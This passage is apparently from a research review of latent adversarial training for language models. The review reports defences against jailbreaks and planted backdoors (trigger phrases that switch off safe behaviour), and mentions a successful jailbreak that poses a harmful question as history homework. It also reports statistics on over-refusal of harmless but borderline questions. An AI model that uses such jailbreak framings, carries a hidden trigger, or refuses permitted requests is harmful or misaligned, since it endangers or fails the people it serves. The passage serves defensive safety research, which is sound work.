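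The disturbances that LAT makes to a model's activations stand in for inputs that nobody has found yet. LAT isn't meant to stop someone who can change the activations directly. Some of the disturbances produce internal states that no real input could produce, and Casper and colleagues argue that this extra coverage lets LAT protect against unknown failures. But some of the training may then go towards problems that can never occur. To limit this, they keep each disturbed activation within the range that appears in the current batch of examples.

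### Results without examples of the failure

The version in the formula is untargeted, since the search only pushes the model away from the desired output. Casper and colleagues tested it on image classification, on deciding whether a text describes someone getting injured, and on text generation with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In each experiment they planted eight trojans, hidden triggers that lead to a particular wrong response. They then trained the model further on clean data, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random disturbances of the activations. For text, ordinary adversarial training disturbed the numbers that represent each word, because a search can't change words gradually.

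Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for robustness, so the researchers trained many versions and compared the best trade-offs. On images, LAT improved the trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack that the model hadn't trained on and for trojans triggered by a small patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of the image, and about 1% for the injury classifier on both human-written attacks and trojans.

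The text-generation results were mixed. LAT was at least as good as ordinary adversarial training at making Llama 2 forget undesirable text. But it was better at removing eight trojans with one dataset and worse at removing the same trojans with another. A developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell which method worked better.

Under certain settings, all three methods left Llama 2's trojans more firmly in place than before training. On images, most versions produced by ordinary adversarial training were more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks than the original model. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than the ordinary method. Its results depended heavily on which layer they disturbed (the fourth of 32 worked best in Llama 2), and they had no principled way to choose a limit on the size of the disturbance. They didn't test jailbreaks.

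### Naming the unwanted behaviour

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested jailbreaks with a targeted version. Here the search pushes the model towards a specific unwanted output $\tilde{y}$:

$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\; \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

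The training step then lowers the loss on the desired output $y_i$ with $\delta_i^*$ applied. Each example therefore needs a prompt, a harmful answer and a harmless one. Part of the specification problem remains, because someone has to specify the unwanted behaviour, though they don't need to know which prompts could trigger it. The researchers perturbed four layers at once, only at the prompt positions, and added ordinary conversations to the training data to keep the model useful.

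For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they compared their method with plain refusal training, which uses the same kinds of answers but no disturbances:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of jailbreaks rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of attacks that start the answer for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of optimized strings of characters | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
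| Score on a broad knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The version with LAT also disturbed the numbers representing the words, and no Llama 3 model was trained with that disturbance alone, so the table can't show how much LAT contributed. The researchers did make that comparison on Llama 2, where adding LAT gave the best robustness on average. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attack successes counted by the automated grader were mistakes. They could still get past the Llama 3 model's defences with a handwritten prompt that presented a harmful question as history homework.

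Adding LAT took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, while a competing method that trains on optimized strings of characters took about 6,600 times as much. Untargeted LAT was comparable or slightly worse against most attacks and much worse against two, but it did less damage to general performance.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors, or trojans, from five models. Each model had a secret phrase that switched off its safe behaviour. The researchers trained the models with DPO, either alone or with LAT, without using the phrase. They then added the phrase to prompts and scored the responses with a reward model, where higher meant safer. In one case the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO alone and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. In another, LAT raised the score only to about 0, compared with 3.9 without the phrase, so some of the backdoor's effect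 remained.

The paper goes further than its evidence when it suggests that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour survives safety training. All five backdoors led to harmful answers of a broad kind already represented in the training data. If a backdoor caused something the developer hadn't thought of, she would have no $\tilde{y}$ to give the search and would have to rely on untargeted LAT, which has a mixed record with trojans.

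The last experiments tried to remove knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%, a model scored 62.5% at first, 37.4% after a standard unlearning method and 26.9% when the researchers added LAT. They then trained the models repeatedly on just two examples of the removed material. The scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Averaged over several such tests, this retraining closed 75% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 60% with it. Much of the knowledge was evidently still there, which ordinary questions had failed to reveal. (In 2025 the Algorithmic Alignment Group took up the related idea of evaluating models by altering them.)

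### Independent tests

*MixAT* (2025) tried several attacks on each of 40 harmful requests and counted a failure if any attack succeeded. The original Llama 3 model failed on 90% of the requests, and the LAT version that Sheshadri and colleagues had released failed on 40%. *MixAT* could not reproduce the 40% result, and its own LAT version, trained with the public code, failed on 67.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, LAT reduced failures from 100% to 75%.

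On a third model, Zephyr, a gentle version of LAT left the failure rate at 97.5%. A stronger version reduced it to 52.5%, but the model's score on the knowledge test fell from 56% to 23%, about what guessing would give.

Their own method adds disturbances to both plain and reworded harmful requests. It reduced failures to 25% on Llama 3 and 15% on Qwen. Training the Llama 3 model cost about $8, compared with $7 for LAT. Part of the gain may come from refusing more often, since the Llama 3 model complied with only 40% of the harmless requests in a test of excessive refusal, compared with 84% for the LAT model they trained themselves.

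Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, found that LAT made models very robust but much less useful. On Llama 3, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75% to 46%. The Llama 2 version handled only 13% of ordinary requests acceptably, down from 78%. These findings are hard to reconcile with the 2024 results. On the first turn of the same conversation benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported 0.59 for their Llama 2 model, while Le and colleagues measured 0.24. Differences in the prompts or the exact model might explain the gap, but the claim that side effects are minimal should be checked before anyone relies on it to choose a defence.

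Le and colleagues then applied targeted LAT to 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", and used no harmful requests. The model had to agree with the good traits and disagree with the bad ones while disturbances pushed it to do the opposite. On Llama 3 this worked nearly as well as LAT against most attacks, and mathematics accuracy stayed at 74%. On Llama 2 the balanced version barely helped. It reduced the success of optimized strings from 40% to 34%, whereas LAT had reduced it to zero.

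Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that after untargeted LAT, two directions in Llama 2's activations accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. They had expected LAT to spread the model's tendency to refuse across many directions, which would make refusal harder to disable. The LAT model was somewhat more robust than the original to interference based on other models' activations, but no better when the interference used its own. This matters mainly for models with public weights, because the interference requires access to the activations.

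### Broader disturbances

Several recent papers trace the remaining weaknesses to training that covers too little. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that adversarially trained models still give harmful answers when someone rephrases a request in the past tense or translates it. They use a second language model to generate a wider variety of likely prompts for training.

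Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that naming a single harmful answer makes the disturbances too similar. Their method searches for many disturbances at once, with no target answer. For each disturbance $k$, they calculate $c_k$, the average change it causes in a deeper layer over a batch of harmful requests. They put these changes side by side in a matrix $C$ and maximize its nuclear norm, which satisfies

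$$\|C\|_* \;\leq\; \sum_k \|c_k\|$$

The two sides are equal only if all the changes are perpendicular to each other. For example, two changes of length 3 give a nuclear norm of 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are perpendicular. The search therefore favours disturbances that have large effects and differ from one another. The model then trains to refuse under all of them.

The table gives the average harmfulness score over seven attacks, where lower is better, and the share of harmless but borderline questions that each model refused:

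| Model | Harmfulness: original | Targeted LAT | Target-free | Refusals: original | Targeted LAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

The two versions differed most clearly on requests disguised as computer code, where targeted LAT lowered the score on Qwen only from 23.3 to 19.9, while the target-free version lowered it to 6.3. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, because training on the 64 most dissimilar disturbances worked as well as training on all 512. The method still needs a set of harmful requests and refusals, so developers have to decide what the model should refuse, though they no longer have to write the harmful answers.

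Researchers also still use LAT as one component among others. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies it to three open models, training a number of weights equal to about 2% of each model's total. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a more efficient variant for classifiers, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses LAT in a baseline for safeguards meant to survive tampering. The language models in all the LAT tests described here had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so these results provide little evidence of how well it would work on the strongest current models.

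### The objective stays the same

LAT addresses a different problem from inverse reward design. It helps when the objective is right but the model doesn't follow it everywhere, as when a model refuses a harmful request in plain English but answers the same request in code. In both versions of LAT, the developer supplies the desired output $y$, and training makes the model keep producing it under disturbance. If the training data for the college chatbot treats answers without the Pell Grant as correct, LAT will train the chatbot to leave the grant out even when a disturbance pushes the chatbot to mention it.

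In one experiment, Le and colleagues reversed the targets, training the model to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones. One automated jailbreak then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model and 6% for the version trained with the proper targets. The effects on other attacks were smaller or mixed, but whether the procedure makes a model safer clearly depends on the targets.

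Excessive refusal seems to be a case of an incomplete objective. The 2024 training data rewarded refusing harmful requests and preserved ordinary conversation, but didn't specifically cover harmless questions that sound dangerous. On a benchmark of such questions, Le and colleagues found that the LAT version of Llama 3 refused 99.6%, while their own model, which they describe as better calibrated, refused 97.3%. Chen and colleagues added 1,000 borderline questions to their training data, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal adds a neglected attribute to the proxy. Their models refused fewer such questions than targeted LAT did, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added data, and the test questions came from the same benchmark.

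Neither of the group's LAT papers connects LAT to reward specification, although Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both. Casper and colleagues present LAT as a defence against failures that developers don't find before release, and cite none of Hadfield-Menell's papers on reward design. Sheshadri and colleagues come closest when they call LAT "a value-neutral technique" for aligning systems with their developer's goals, and warn against confusing alignment with safety. The earlier study of false statements makes the link more directly, because it found that a missing label made the objective easier to hack.

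LAT made the unlearned models more resistant to retraining, which is useful if the developer was right to remove the knowledge. But if she trained the model towards the wrong behaviour, the same resistance might make her mistake harder to correct, and neither paper tests for this.
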